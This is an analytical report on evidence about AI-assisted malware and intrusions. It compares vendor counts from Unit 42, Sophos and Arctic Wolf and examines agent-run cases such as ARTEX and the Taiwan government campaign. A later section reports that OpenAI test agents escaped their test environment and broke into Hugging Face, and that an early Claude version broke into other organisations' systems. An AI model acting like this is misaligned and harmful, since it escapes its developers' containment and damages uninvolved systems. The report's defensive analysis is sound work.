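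OpenAI's recent reports contain less about break-ins. The latest, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two covert campaigns to influence public opinion, one from Russia and one from Iran. The June report also covered influence operations, and the February case studies were mostly about influence operations and scams.

OpenAI's October 2025 report is more useful for understanding intrusions. OpenAI (2025) said it had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024, counting every kind of misuse. It wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and that they were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. In one case, Russian-speaking criminals used ChatGPT to develop password stealers and a program for controlling victims' computers. The report supports the idea that methods stay the same, but it is over a year old and models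 have become much more capable since. OpenAI also has an interest in saying that its products don't give criminals new abilities.

### Who is missing from each record

| Evidence | Size | Period | Mainly missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talos's logs, via Biasini | Not stated | Published August 2026 | Careful attackers |
| OALABS | One attacker's working folder | June 2026 | Other attackers |
| Guru and colleagues | 832 banned accounts | March 2025 to March 2026 | Accounts that Anthropic didn't catch |
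| Anthropic's case reports | Selected cases | December 2025 to August 2026 | Typical misuse |
| OpenAI's latest report | Two influence operations | Published October 2026 | Break-ins |

Recovered logs come from people careless enough to expose them, who may also be careless in how they use AI. The person with the mailing list showed little interest in reviewing the AI's code and accepted weak security. The logs could therefore overstate how much attackers leave to the AI and understate how good the results would be for a careful attacker.

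The AI companies' data have the opposite problem, since they cover only the accounts that a company caught. An attacker whom Anthropic never notices doesn't appear in its analysis, so its enforcement looks better than it is. Recovered logs make refusals look less effective than they are, because someone who gives up after a refusal leaves few files for Talos to find.

The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of attackers. Guru and colleagues treat each account as one attacker, but in OpenAI's malware case a single operator seemed to be managing several accounts. Other attackers use access keys stolen from paying customers, so the AI company sees their activity under the customer's name. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, in which case each company sees only part of it.

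The largest gap in this evidence is attackers' use of open-weight models on their own computers. Talos's study mainly covers cloud-based tools, and AI companies see only activity on their own services. Brockman wrote for OpenAI in *The Defender's Window* (August 2026) that companies had released open-weight models with hacking abilities only a few months behind those of the best models. If skilled attackers switch to open-weight models, AI companies could catch fewer accounts even as attackers use AI more.

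## How much malware uses AI

Researchers can also look for AI in the malware itself, even if its maker used an open-weight model that no AI company monitors. But AI's contribution is hard to recognise. Malware that contacts a language model while it runs has to contain code for doing so, but malware written with a chatbot's help may look like any other.

Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples linked to AI and found only 12 of them, or 3%, on customers' machines. News reports in late August 2026 cited the 3% figure, which is a share of the AI-linked malware that researchers already knew about. Nobody has measured the share of all malware that uses AI, and it could be much higher or lower than 3%.

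### How Unit 42 chose its 405 samples

In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, McBroom (2026) gathered the samples for Unit 42 from the company's automated malware analyses, published research and VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus programs and keeps copies. Each sample is a file with its own hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes.

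Unit 42 deliberately used a broad definition, which included any file where AI was part of how it worked, how it reached victims or how its makers branded it. The collection therefore ranges from ransomware driven by a language model to ordinary cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the file name.

The team then searched for the 405 hashes in records from customers' machines, leaving out test accounts, and found 12. It also searched the files that customers' firewalls and machines had sent in for analysis, and found about 15 to 20. It is unclear how many of those were among the 12. Unit 42 writes that about 97% of the samples never reached a customer's machine or firewall, but if the second search found at least 15, the figure is at most about 96%.

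Most of the samples that never turned up seem to be demonstrations. Some of the ransomware demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover the money. Many samples would attack only the computer they ran on or addresses inside a private network, and had been uploaded once, by a research organisation or a university. Other samples came from companies testing their own defences, which often uploaded the same file several times during office hours. The rest were ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it. Unit 42 doesn't say how many samples were in each group.

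The malware with AI names is hard to reconcile with Unit 42's summary, which says the 97% "exist only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal". The study itself calls these files a real threat to anyone who downloads them. Criminals presumably make fake ChatGPT installers to infect people, and some of those people may not be Palo Alto Networks customers. The search can show only that the files didn't appear in the company's records.

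### The 12 samples on customers' machines

| Malware | Files | Link to AI, according to Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec, ransomware | 8 | Several researchers think a language model wrote part of it |
| Recipe Lister, a fake recipe finder | 1 | "Trojanized AI application" |
| Oyster, a backdoor in a fake Dropbox installer | 1 | Attackers use AI to write such installers quickly |
| Rhadamanthys, which steals information | 1 | Earlier reports placed it in an AI-enabled chain of infection |
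| A fake component of the antivirus program 360 Total Security | 1 | It arrived alongside AI-branded lures |

The study's text refers to seven FunkSec variants, but its list of files has eight. The list is probably right, because the total reaches 12 only with eight.

FunkSec accounts for eight of the 12 samples found in use. For the other four, Unit 42 presents no specific evidence that AI wrote any of the code. It included the fake antivirus component only because of the lures that came with it. Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 as contacting a language model while running, although the study's subtitle refers to "agentic execution".

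FunkSec's makers built seven of the variants between 1 and 6 January 2025. Unit 42 thinks this pace suggests they had help from a language model. It may be right, but attackers can also produce new versions quickly without one. One example is XCSSET, which Unit 42 analysed in another of the August releases. This family of Mac malware dates from 2020 and spreads through software developers' project files. The attackers' server rebuilds one of its components every few hours, and Unit 42 saw the server deliver eight different versions to a single machine within 24 hours.

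The XCSSET researchers don't attribute this to AI. They describe using AI only in their own analysis, where a language model helped them recover the original names the attackers had scrambled in the code.

Recipe Lister was the most widespread of the 12, appearing at more than 50 organisations and setting off over 9,600 alerts. Unit 42 says its products blocked the file every time. Counting by sample gives Recipe Lister the same weight as a single FunkSec build, so 3% of samples could represent a small or a large share of attacks. Unit 42 also cites Recipe Lister as evidence that AI brands are effective bait, though its description of the file includes a recipe finder and a misleading signature but no AI brand.

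### What the 3% can show

Suppose Palo Alto Networks found 10,000 different malicious files on its customers' machines in those months. The 12 known AI-linked samples would make up 0.12% of them. If attackers had also used AI to write 2,000 of the other files without leaving any sign of it, the real share would be about 20%. Unit 42 would have reported 3% in both cases, because it started from a list of files that someone had already linked to AI.

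This is a serious limitation because attackers often write code with the same assistants as other programmers, as the logs Biasini analysed show. If an attacker tidies up the code, or compiles it, which removes the comments, an analyst may have no reason to suspect AI.

The data are also old. The records from customers' machines run from December 2024 to June 2025, ending about 14 months before Unit 42 published the study in August 2026. Models have become much better at programming since then. Unit 42 doesn't say when it collected the 405 samples, and any that first appeared after June 2025 couldn't be in those records. If 200 of them were that recent, the 12 would be 6% of the remaining 205.

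Searching by hash can miss malware too. If Unit 42 had known only one of the eight XCSSET versions, a search for that version's hash would have missed the other seven. The more often attackers change their files, the more such a search undercounts them.

Unit 42's products raised an alert for all 12 samples. The company concludes that existing defences catch AI-written malware as they catch any other, by watching what a program does and detecting suspicious signatures. This is plausible, and it supports the August roundup's view that the methods are familiar. But it holds only for malware that researchers had already identified, so a program that got past every product would not have been among the 405.

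*AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026), an article on the trade site SecurityWeek, draws a stronger conclusion from the study. Unit 42 similarly writes that malware authors haven't succeeded in using AI to get their programs into defended environments. Neither has a comparison to support its claim. To find out whether AI changes the success rate, Unit 42 would need to search the same records for a similar set of ordinary malware from the same sources. If about 3% of those files also turned up, AI would have made no difference. The study's only measure of development speed is the dates of the FunkSec builds.

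*Russia starts blocking DoH and DoT* (Cimpanu, 2026), in the security newsletter Risky Bulletin, included the short headline "AI malware is not that common" on 26 August, the day after Unit 42's study. The timing suggests that the headline refers to the study. If so, it is broader than the evidence, which shows that known AI-linked malware was uncommon on the machines of one company's customers in the first half of 2025.

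### AI in a year of Sophos cases

Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* gives a more recent count, covering July 2025 to June 2026. Sophos, which monitors customers' systems and responds to attacks on them, had tagged 86 cases as involving AI. Its analysts reviewed these and found that 34 were attacks that involved AI, 27 only happened to contain an AI-related keyword, and 25 were harmless AI tools for software developers that had set off an alarm. CrowdStrike's hunters also had difficulty telling ordinary AI activity from attacks.

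The analysts added four cases from other investigations, for a total of 38. In 35 of these, attackers exploited people's interest in AI products, and in 30 they impersonated AI software. A typical victim searched for an AI coding tool, clicked on a malicious advertisement and followed installation instructions on a convincing fake site. Attackers impersonated Claude most often, in 26 cases. The malware was usually conventional, as were the defences that stopped it.

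Attackers used AI as a tool in only three cases. In one, the attacker used the coding assistant Cursor to work on software for avoiding detection. In another, a ransomware attack, some of the code had the neat structure and running commentary typical of a language model. The ransomware also encrypted its own ransom note, so the victim couldn't read it. Sophos thinks AI may have produced the ransomware but calls the evidence circumstantial.

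The evidence of AI use is much clearer in the third case. An attacker broke into a financial company and installed a custom program for controlling its computers through the messaging service Slack. Sophos matched the program to a public code repository whose history recorded changes by two accounts, one apparently belonging to the attacker and the other named "claude". Claude had worked on the program as a coding agent over several days. If the attacker had kept the repository private, Sophos would have had much less reason to count this as a case of AI use.

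All three were among the four cases that analysts added by hand, so the original tags had apparently identified only attackers who used AI products as bait, and none who used AI as a tool. The tags seem to work well for AI brand names, which appear in web addresses and file names, but poorly for code that AI wrote, so three is a minimum. Sophos doesn't say how many cases it handled in total, so the percentage is unknown.

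### Arctic Wolf's 22,331 files

The security company Arctic Wolf searched malware code for signs of AI and found about 55 times as many samples as Unit 42 collected. Between February 2025 and February 2026, 22,331 files in several malware repositories matched Arctic Wolf's AI-related detection rules. The company concludes that AI-assisted malware has become a routine part of attackers' work.

Arctic Wolf wrote its rules in YARA, a language for describing patterns to search for in files. Some look for the long explanatory comments and numbered steps that chatbots often add. Others look for stored access keys to AI services or for code that contacts those services. Two rules that look for emoji in code produced 39% of the matches.

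An emoji in a malicious script is a reasonable clue that AI was used, since chatbots often add them, but people use them too. Arctic Wolf doesn't give the error rate of the rules, so readers can't tell how far to trust the total. Its analysts examined 92 of the files (0.4%) by hand. They chose these to cover different programming languages and unusual behaviour, not at random, so the results can't be used to estimate how many of the other matches were correct.

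The choice of files also affects the finding about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model came out in January 2025. More than half of a group of manually reviewed files had names beginning with "deepseek_", but the analysts had favoured files with distinctive clues to their origin, such as a model's name. As better evidence, Arctic Wolf found working code containing the reference marks that DeepSeek adds when it searches the web. The attackers had apparently pasted in the model's answer without removing them.

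At the time of collection, antivirus programs that compare files with known malware did not flag 39% of the files. Arctic Wolf takes this to mean that much of the code is new. Some of the files may also be harmless, since these programs would not flag a harmless script containing an emoji. When the company tested a selection of the files in its laboratory, its own products blocked most before they could start. This agrees with Unit 42's view that products that examine a program's structure and behaviour can catch AI-written malware, though both companies sell such products.

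Many of the programs were poorly made. Some tried to load a well-known password-stealing program as if it were a Python library and crashed immediately. One, labeled a rootkit (malware that hides deep in a system), could spread and mine cryptocurrency, but bugs kept it from hiding. Others were mature products, such as NyxStealer, a password stealer that its makers sell to other criminals. It had gone through six generations and showed signs of both AI-written structure and careful human work.

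Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4% of the files, or about 310, to groups it already knew. The company attributes most of the rest to unknown or less skilled authors. But skilled attackers may be under-represented, because they are more likely to remove the comments, emoji and file names that the rules detect.

The monthly count rose sharply in March 2025 and then stayed roughly level. Arctic Wolf recorded 155 files in February and 1,441 in March, which it describes as a step change after the release of R1. The series starts after that release, so a jump in its second month could also come from the way the company started collecting files. The average was 1,867 files a month from March to August 2025 and 1,758 over the next six months. Uploads of AI-written malware may have levelled off, or they may have kept growing while attackers stopped leaving the obvious signs that these rules detect.

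Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, made a similar claim in August but gave no count. According to Gadget's *AI advances malware threat* (2026), Kaspersky reported that language models can write substantial portions of malicious software, from the initial framework to working modules. Its two examples were FunkSec and Revenge Hotels, a 2025 campaign in which attackers used models to write parts of the code that infects a machine and downloads more malware. FunkSec is also the main example in Unit 42's study, so the two companies' evidence isn't independent.

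### Malware that calls a model while it runs

Some malware sends requests to a language model from the victim's device. The attacker doesn't have to write every step in advance, because the model can respond to what is on the device.

PromptSpy, malware for Android phones, uses Google's Gemini to operate the phone's screen. It sends Gemini a goal and a description of the buttons and text on the screen. Gemini returns an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and where to perform it, and the malware carries it out. PromptSpy used this method to pin itself in the phone's list of recent apps, which makes it harder to remove. Phones from different makers arrange their screens differently, so a fixed set of taps might work on one and fail on another.

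ESET discovered PromptSpy and calls it the first known Android malware to use generative AI in this way. In its review of the first half of 2026, ESET describes such malware as "still rare" and thinks the safeguards in language models are probably slowing its adoption. It also found that attackers in general were adapting established techniques instead of relying on entirely new ones.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) treats PromptSpy as a bigger development. Its analysts found that the attackers could give the model different goals, so the same malware could do much more than pin itself to a list. They regard PromptSpy as a sign of a shift to malware that acts on its own. The report doesn't say how many phones PromptSpy infected. Google had disabled the accounts and other resources behind it and found no apps containing it in the Play store.

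Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* first reported in November 2025 that attackers were using such malware in real operations. *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a blog post by a member of Google's team, more clearly distinguishes PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state group APT28 had used in live operations, from PROMPTFLUX, an experiment that tried to rewrite its own code with Gemini's help. Sophos cites LAMEHUG, also linked to APT28, as the prominent public example. LAMEHUG appears to be PROMPTSTEAL under another name, and it used an open-weight model hosted by Hugging Face to write its commands.

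A third program, HONESTCUE, uses Gemini to write the code for its next stage and runs that code in memory, leaving no finished copy on the disk for antivirus software to find. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) reported in February that a single user had uploaded the samples to VirusTotal, possibly to test whether antivirus programs caught them. The analysts thought HONESTCUE was still a proof of concept, made by one person or a small group.

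Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) reports that Unit 42 studied two malware programs with AI components in March. One was an information stealer whose connection to an old OpenAI model did nothing useful, which the researchers called "AI theater". The other used a model to assess whether the computer looked safe to infect before installing its main program.

These reports describe only a few programs by name, yet about 8% of Arctic Wolf's files, or nearly 1,800, matched a rule for code that contacts an AI service while running. The difference is partly because Arctic Wolf counted files, and one developer can upload many versions of the same program, as HONESTCUE's apparently did. The rule also matches code for contacting a model even if the code doesn't work or the program never reached a victim. Where the code did work, Arctic Wolf found mostly simple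 uses, such as making up names or writing messages.

Contacting a model also has disadvantages for the attacker. The malware usually needs an internet connection and an account with an AI company, which can cut off its access. The attackers behind PromptSpy had prepared for this with a way to change the access key remotely. The traffic may also reveal the malware on a computer that has no reason to contact an AI service. Ordinary code that a model wrote beforehand has neither problem, which may be why attackers seem to use AI far more for writing malware than for running it.

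AI-written code can still do something unusual on the victim's machine. In its May report, Google described two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that suspected Russian attackers had used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained large amounts of harmless code, written by a language model, to distract from the malicious part. LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 places. In CANFAIL, the model had left comments saying which blocks of code weren't used. Neither program needs to contact a model while running, so a count of malware that does would miss them.

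### Why the counts differ

The companies looked in different places and defined AI malware differently. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* uses a five-level scale that ranges from experiments, such as a ransomware prototype for which AI mainly generated code, to systems that run whole campaigns without human oversight. Unit 42 and Sophos use the term even more broadly, including malware whose only connection with AI is the name.

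| Source | What it counted | Where it looked | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | Known files with any link to AI, including branding | Customers' machines | December 2024 to June 2025 | 12 of 405 |
| Sophos | Attacks involving AI, including branding | Customers' cases | July 2025 to June 2026 | 38, of which 3 used AI as a tool |
| Arctic Wolf | Files with signs of AI in the code | Malware repositories | February 2025 to February 2026 | 22,331 |
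| Arctic Wolf | Files with code for contacting a model | Malware repositories | February 2025 to February 2026 | About 1,800 |

Repositories contain experiments, tests and failed programs as well as malware from real attacks, so researchers can find many samples there even if few appear on customers' machines. None of the companies says how much malware it searched in total, so none of the four results gives the share of all malware that uses AI.

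The claim that AI malware is uncommon is well supported for malware that calls a model while it runs. Sophos had no confirmed case in its own data, and ESET, which discovered one of the best-known examples, still considers such malware rare. It also leaves a trace that analysts can look for. The claim is probably wrong by now for malware that attackers wrote with AI's help. Two-thirds of the banned accounts Anthropic studied had used Claude to develop malware, a category that includes custom scripts. Most malware written this way would be hard to recognise as AI-written.

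Palo Alto Networks has the kind of data that could produce a better estimate. Unit 42's August study of malware traffic covered 4 million automated analyses from a single 30-day period. It found that 20.11% of malware samples tried to reach a control server, the computer from which an attacker sends instructions. Of those, 45.32%, or about 9% of all the malware samples, connected at least once directly to a numerical internet address, without first looking up a name such as example.com. Defences that check only name lookups would miss these connections.

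The study didn't look for AI, but researchers could check a random sample from a collection of that size for signs of it. Running the same check on malware from before 2022 would measure false alarms. The result would be an actual share, though a minimum, since the check would miss AI use that left no such signs. Repeating it every year could show a trend.

Even a good count of files would miss one growing use of AI. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous frameworks of several agents. These agents can run on the attacker's own servers and break into a victim's network with ordinary commands and existing hacking tools, so the files left behind might contain nothing written by AI.

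## Intrusions in which AI did part or most of the work

Counts of malware and phishing can leave out AI agents, so testing the "familiar attacks, faster" claim also requires examining individual cases. In the simplest case, AI wrote a single script. In others, AI agents chose targets or ran an attack for days, and in one, no human attacker took part.

### AI-written tools in attacks run by people

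Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes an intrusion on 3 June 2026, when an attacker logged in to a company's Windows server with stolen credentials. Within minutes, the attacker ran an AI-written script that listed the network's users, computers and groups. About half an hour later, they installed a program that copies files to Amazon's cloud storage. The program is legitimate, but thieves often misuse it. The attacker then used a well-known hacking tool to look for more shared folders.

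The evidence that AI wrote the script is unusually good. The script's title ends with "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the attacker had pasted error messages into a chatbot until the code worked. The script also contained an example server name that the attacker had never replaced. It tried five ways of finding the network's main server, where a programmer would normally use one or two, and finished by producing a neatly formatted report that an attacker would have little use for.

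A person made every decision in this attack, which seems to have worked. Huntress writes that AI "isn't changing the game" here, but also that attackers who use AI this way can run damaging campaigns "faster than ever", though it doesn't give times for similar attacks without AI. The script may not have saved the attacker any time, because existing tools already map networks. But it was new, so security products that look for known files wouldn't have recognised it.

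Huntress has also given different answers on how much AI helps unskilled attackers, and the three intrusions it describes are too few to settle the question. Its *Reflecting on AI in 2025* describes two earlier intrusions with scripts that looked AI-written. In one, Huntress removed the attacker before they could get any further, and concluded that AI can't make up for a lack of skill. In the later post, Huntress says AI lets unsophisticated attackers produce "highly capable, evasive tooling".

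Some attackers use AI for more of the preparation. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks on government and financial systems* (2026) covers a campaign that researchers at Hunt.io discovered in June. The attackers used Claude Code and DeepSeek to rework exploits, think through ways around defences and make phishing pages. They stole employee data from a Thai government system through SQL injection, in which a website runs a visitor's input as a database command. Programmers have known about this flaw since the 1990s.

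Google's finding that criminals had probably used AI to develop a zero-day is more serious. The attacker in the Huntress case could have downloaded a tool that did the same job as the script, but someone has to discover a zero-day first, and installing every available update won't stop an attack that uses one. NOVA's results make it plausible that AI can do much of the work of finding one. Attackers used zero-days long before AI, though, so if Google is right, the case shows AI making an existing but rare and expensive method easier to get.

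### UAT-10147 and its 650,000 targets

UAT-10147 is Cisco Talos's name for a Chinese-speaking criminal group that breaks into web servers and uses them to manipulate search results. According to CyberInsider, Talos found that the group's servers held AI-written guides and scripts for testing exploits, working out why they had failed and installing tools for later access. One guide contained details from a real intrusion, so the group was apparently using it in attacks. Chen (2026), in *UAT-10147 deploys SPECTRE*, also found signs of AI in the group's custom malware.

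*Countering AI with AI* (Chen, 2026) analyses 6,360 files from a server that the group had left open to the internet. The files contain target lists and scan results for 656,857 systems, but much less evidence of successful break-ins. Baccio warned in Talos's newsletter (*Is cyber missing the marque*) that attackers can now scale complex attacks "with ruthless efficiency", but the group's files show less success than that suggests.

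ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147's Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* (2026) reports that one exploit worked on 24 of 13,028 servers, or 0.2%. Another worked on 18 servers, and a third, which the group had used AI to adapt from a public exploit, got past the login on 19. Together, they worked on at most 61 servers, fewer than one for every 10,000 systems in the files. The true success rate may be higher, because the group may not have attacked every system on its lists. The three flaws these exploits targeted already had patches and were on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

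The group put more effort into a Vietnamese government server that ran mapping software. It tried several methods, and its confirmed success was downloading two files that revealed usernames, which it then used to try to guess passwords. It also spent ten days trying to crack an encryption key and failed.

AI's share of this work is uncertain. Talos found strong signs of AI authorship in 209 files, about 3% of the total, and the evidence for the rest was mixed or inconclusive. Talos used a language model to help sort the files. Chen notes that judgements about AI authorship needed much more human checking than tasks such as building a timeline.

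The group also found targets with ordinary scanning tools that predate chatbots, so the 650,000 targets alone are not a sign of AI. AI more likely helped the group try many kinds of flaw. ThreatRoundup's headline fairly describes the group's results, but nobody knows how often the group succeeded before it had AI.

### The agent that chose its own targets

In the campaign that Unit 42 reported in July, AI made more of the decisions. One person in Zhuhai, China, set up an agent running on DeepSeek and sent it orders through Telegram. Unit 42 recovered one of the agent's attack sessions, from 7 May, and found no instructions in it after the initial task.

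The agent started with a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 installations and one vulnerable target, but the exploit needed a setting that the owner hadn't switched on. The agent gave up on Langflow, compared ten families of software and chose n8n, which companies use to automate routine work. It wrote in its log that it chose n8n because the flaw there had the maximum severity score of 10 and a published proof of concept was popular.

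The agent sampled about 100 of the 25,209 n8n installations in China, checked roughly 40 and found three running a vulnerable version. The exploit also needed a form that accepts files without a login, and none of the three had one. The agent then scanned more than 50 others and found no such form on them either. The recovered session ends there.

The agent had relied partly on the severity score, while an experienced attacker might have checked the exploit's requirements before choosing the target.

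The same person also attacked by hand, using ordinary scripts, and did better, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers. All the confirmed damage came from this manual work. The agent tried flaws in only two products, though the campaign is known for its seven vulnerabilities. The case allows a rare comparison of one attacker's results with and without an AI agent, but a weak one, because the two sets of attacks used different flaws and Unit 42 recovered only one full session.

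Unit 42 nevertheless concludes that AI let the attacker "dramatically increase the speed and scale" of their campaigns, and says the agent did hundreds of hours of targeting work in minutes. The second claim is hard to believe, because the work consisted of comparing ten kinds of software and checking the versions on about 40 servers, which a person could probably do in a day or two. Unit 42's claim that the agent came close to succeeding is more convincing, since the exploits could have worked on servers with weaker settings.

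### ARTEX and attacks on many organisations at once

By October, AI agents were getting into well-known targets. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes how Vapor Panda, a Chinese-linked espionage group, used ARTEX, an open-source system of AI agents built for security testing. Cornelißen (2026), in *ARTEX*, reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. Most were foreign ministries and other government bodies.

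In ARTEX, a lead agent coordinates other agents that plan and carry out the work. Trent (2026) writes in *ARTEX at Scale* that the agents switched routes when blocked and avoided computers with security software that might detect them. A person directed the campaign but was "mostly steering, not typing". In one intrusion, the models took in about 1.4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) for planning alone, roughly 10,000 books' worth, though much of it was probably the same material reread.

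CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine organisations and saw password guessing and searches for credentials at at least 12 others. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) gives a much higher number in the headline, 140 compromised targets. That number may include individual systems or less certain break-ins, so nine is the safer figure for organisations.

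Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek Against 200+ Organizations* (2026) reports extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries, but notes that no government or victim has confirmed CrowdStrike's account.

Spies broke into foreign ministries long before they had AI. Cornelißen reports that Vapor Panda probably used ARTEX to gain more access in less time, and that its mission hadn't changed. This fits the August roundup's view quite well, although the number of simultaneous intrusions stands out more than the speed of any one of them.

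ARTEX's author had withdrawn it on 8 October, nine days before the campaign began. However, *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (YAC News, 2026) reports that copies and a paid edition are still in use, and that one copy contained a backdoor. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) also covers Kaspersky's findings on a similar platform, CyberStrikeAI.

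The August figures on breakout time don't show how much time agents save. The most direct estimate comes from a different case. CyberScoop reports that Unit 42 was investigating an attack on a customer in which agents exploited 50 applications and other weaknesses in less than 10 hours. Unit 42's Rubin estimates that this would have taken at least 10 days before AI, which would make the attack at least 24 times as fast. The estimate is one investigator's judgement rather than a measurement.

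The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal who used a team of agents to carry out the attack. Ordinary scripts can also collect credentials in bulk, so the number of credentials and the time taken don't on their own show what the agents added.

### Four days inside Taiwan's government systems

The AI-run campaign against Taiwan's government in July 2026 involved even less human control. Dream, an Israeli security company, uncovered the campaign and found the attackers' working files. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, the attackers built their system from two open-source agent platforms. One of them, Hermes, was also the basis of the agent in Unit 42's case.

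The system attacked in 12 waves over about four days, with up to eight agents working at once on different targets or techniques. It mapped 21 connected government systems, got into 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records.

The system first downloaded code that a government web portal sends to every visitor, according to *Five AI attacks. The same three blind spots* (Cardiet, 2026). In that code, it found technical details of the login service and two signing keys, which software uses to prove that a message or login is genuine. Cardiet writes that any security tester does this in the first hour, but considers it new that software did it, ranked the results and moved on without waiting for instructions.

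TechRadar's *World first autonomous end to end AI attack against Taiwan* quotes a similar view from Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security company Black Duck, who said the agents "invented nothing new" to run the attack. He said every confirmed route into the systems came from familiar failures in logins and in the connections between programs.

People built the system and presumably chose Taiwan's government as its target. The agents then decided what to do next without human intervention, according to KEYT. KEYT also quotes Kenny Huang, chair of the Taiwan Network Information Center, as saying this is believed to be the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. Other governments may have been attacked this way without noticing or announcing it.

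This case is stronger than the ARTEX one because the victim confirmed the attack. Al-Monitor's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month AI driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese ministry acknowledged it a day after Dream published its findings. The detailed figures still come from Dream. Many experts suspect a Chinese operator, but neither Dream nor Taiwan has confirmed this.

Four days isn't especially fast. The Sinobi ransomware group encrypted a whole network in about three days, and Talos's account of that attack doesn't mention AI. The attacker in the Huntress case was ready to copy files within an hour. So the Taiwan campaign is good evidence that AI can run an attack with little supervision, but not that it does so faster than skilled people.

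### Hugging Face and other test incidents

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. No criminal or foreign government directed them. According to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, independent research groups found that hundreds of OpenAI agents had taken part. OpenAI said the agents had acted in "unexpected" ways.

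OpenAI's staff explained at Black Hat that the agents were looking for shortcuts. Nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a victim. Companies usually plan their defences around people who might want something from them, such as money or secrets. A company could now face an attack only because its systems are useful for someone else's test.

Security Arsenal (2026) reports a similar incident involving Anthropic, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems in January 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in September, and it was the fourth such incident the company had acknowledged. Eight months passed between the break-in and the disclosure, so the public record probably lags well behind events.

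These incidents also raise the question of who is responsible. Schneier on Security's *Detailed timeline of OpenAI's cyberattack on Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the attack to OpenAI in its title. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and he and 14 other attorneys general have asked it to preserve documents.

Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* treats the Taiwan campaign and incidents like these as "two sides of the same exposure condition", in which AI systems act beyond the limits their developers intended. Both fit that description, but preventing them requires different measures. The agents in Taiwan did what their operator wanted, so catching the operator might prevent another attack. Nobody wanted the break-in at Hugging Face, so preventing another one depends mainly on how AI companies contain and monitor their tests.

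### Old weaknesses or a new kind of attack

People who call these attacks familiar are mostly looking at how the attackers got in. They have a strong case on that measure, since the criminals and spies mostly relied on stolen passwords, known flaws and exposed keys. Others see a change in kind because they are looking at who made the decisions, which differs much more from case to case.

| Case | Who chose the targets | Who chose the next steps | Confirmed result |
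|---|---|---|---|
| Windows network, Huntress | A person | A person | Network mapped |
| UAT-10147, ThreatRoundup | People | People, with AI-written guides | Access to up to 61 servers |
| Agent's attacks, Unit 42 | Mostly AI | AI | None |
| ARTEX, Cornelißen and Trent | People | Mostly AI, under a person's direction | Break-ins at nine organisations |
| Taiwan, SecureWorld | People at first, then AI | AI | 85 accounts, over 2,500 records |
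| Hugging Face, PBS | No person | AI | A break-in |

For decades, criminals have used scripts that can try the same exploit on 13,000 servers. But a script usually stops when a server isn't set up as the script's author expected, and someone has to work out what to try next. This has limited how many difficult targets a group can attack at once. If agents can find another route at each target, as CrowdStrike says they did in the ARTEX campaign, a small group can run many intrusions that each used to need a skilled person.

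This is the best argument for a change in kind, and the ARTEX and Taiwan cases support it much better than UAT-10147 does. UAT-10147 mostly tried known exploits on a very long list of servers, which attackers could do before AI. The argument would be stronger if CrowdStrike or Dream had shown how many of the agents' successes depended on a change of plan and how often a person stepped in.

The changes could also affect detection. Security Arsenal's writer has spent 15 years building detection methods around human habits such as tiredness and typing mistakes, and thinks those methods are losing value. Huntress is more optimistic because AI can rewrite a script but can't easily change the steps needed to map a network. Both may be right, since an agent still has to search the network but may not pause or mistype.

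The dispute makes little difference to what many defenders should do first. Installing the available patches would have closed all three flaws that UAT-10147 exploited successfully, whether a person or an AI was attacking. The dispute matters more for how many attacks a security team should expect to handle at once, and for whether a small organisation can still assume that it isn't worth a skilled attacker's time.

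AI agents may yet carry out less familiar kinds of attack. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, published in March 2026, argues that systems able to automate months-long campaigns could be only a few years away. The Taiwan campaign lasted four days, and the ARTEX campaign's 11 days covered many separate intrusions. Neither shows that agents can stay hidden in one network for months, which is much of what makes the best state-backed spies dangerous.

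### What single cases can't show

These cases don't show how common such attacks are. Security companies publish the cases that seem new or alarming, and journalists choose the most striking of those. Companies might never publish a separate report on an ordinary break-in in which an agent did half the work, or on an agent that failed on its first attempt.

Which cases become public also depends largely on luck. Unit 42's attacker, UAT-10147 and Vapor Panda all left files open to the internet, so these cases are biased towards careless attackers, as Talos's prompt logs are.

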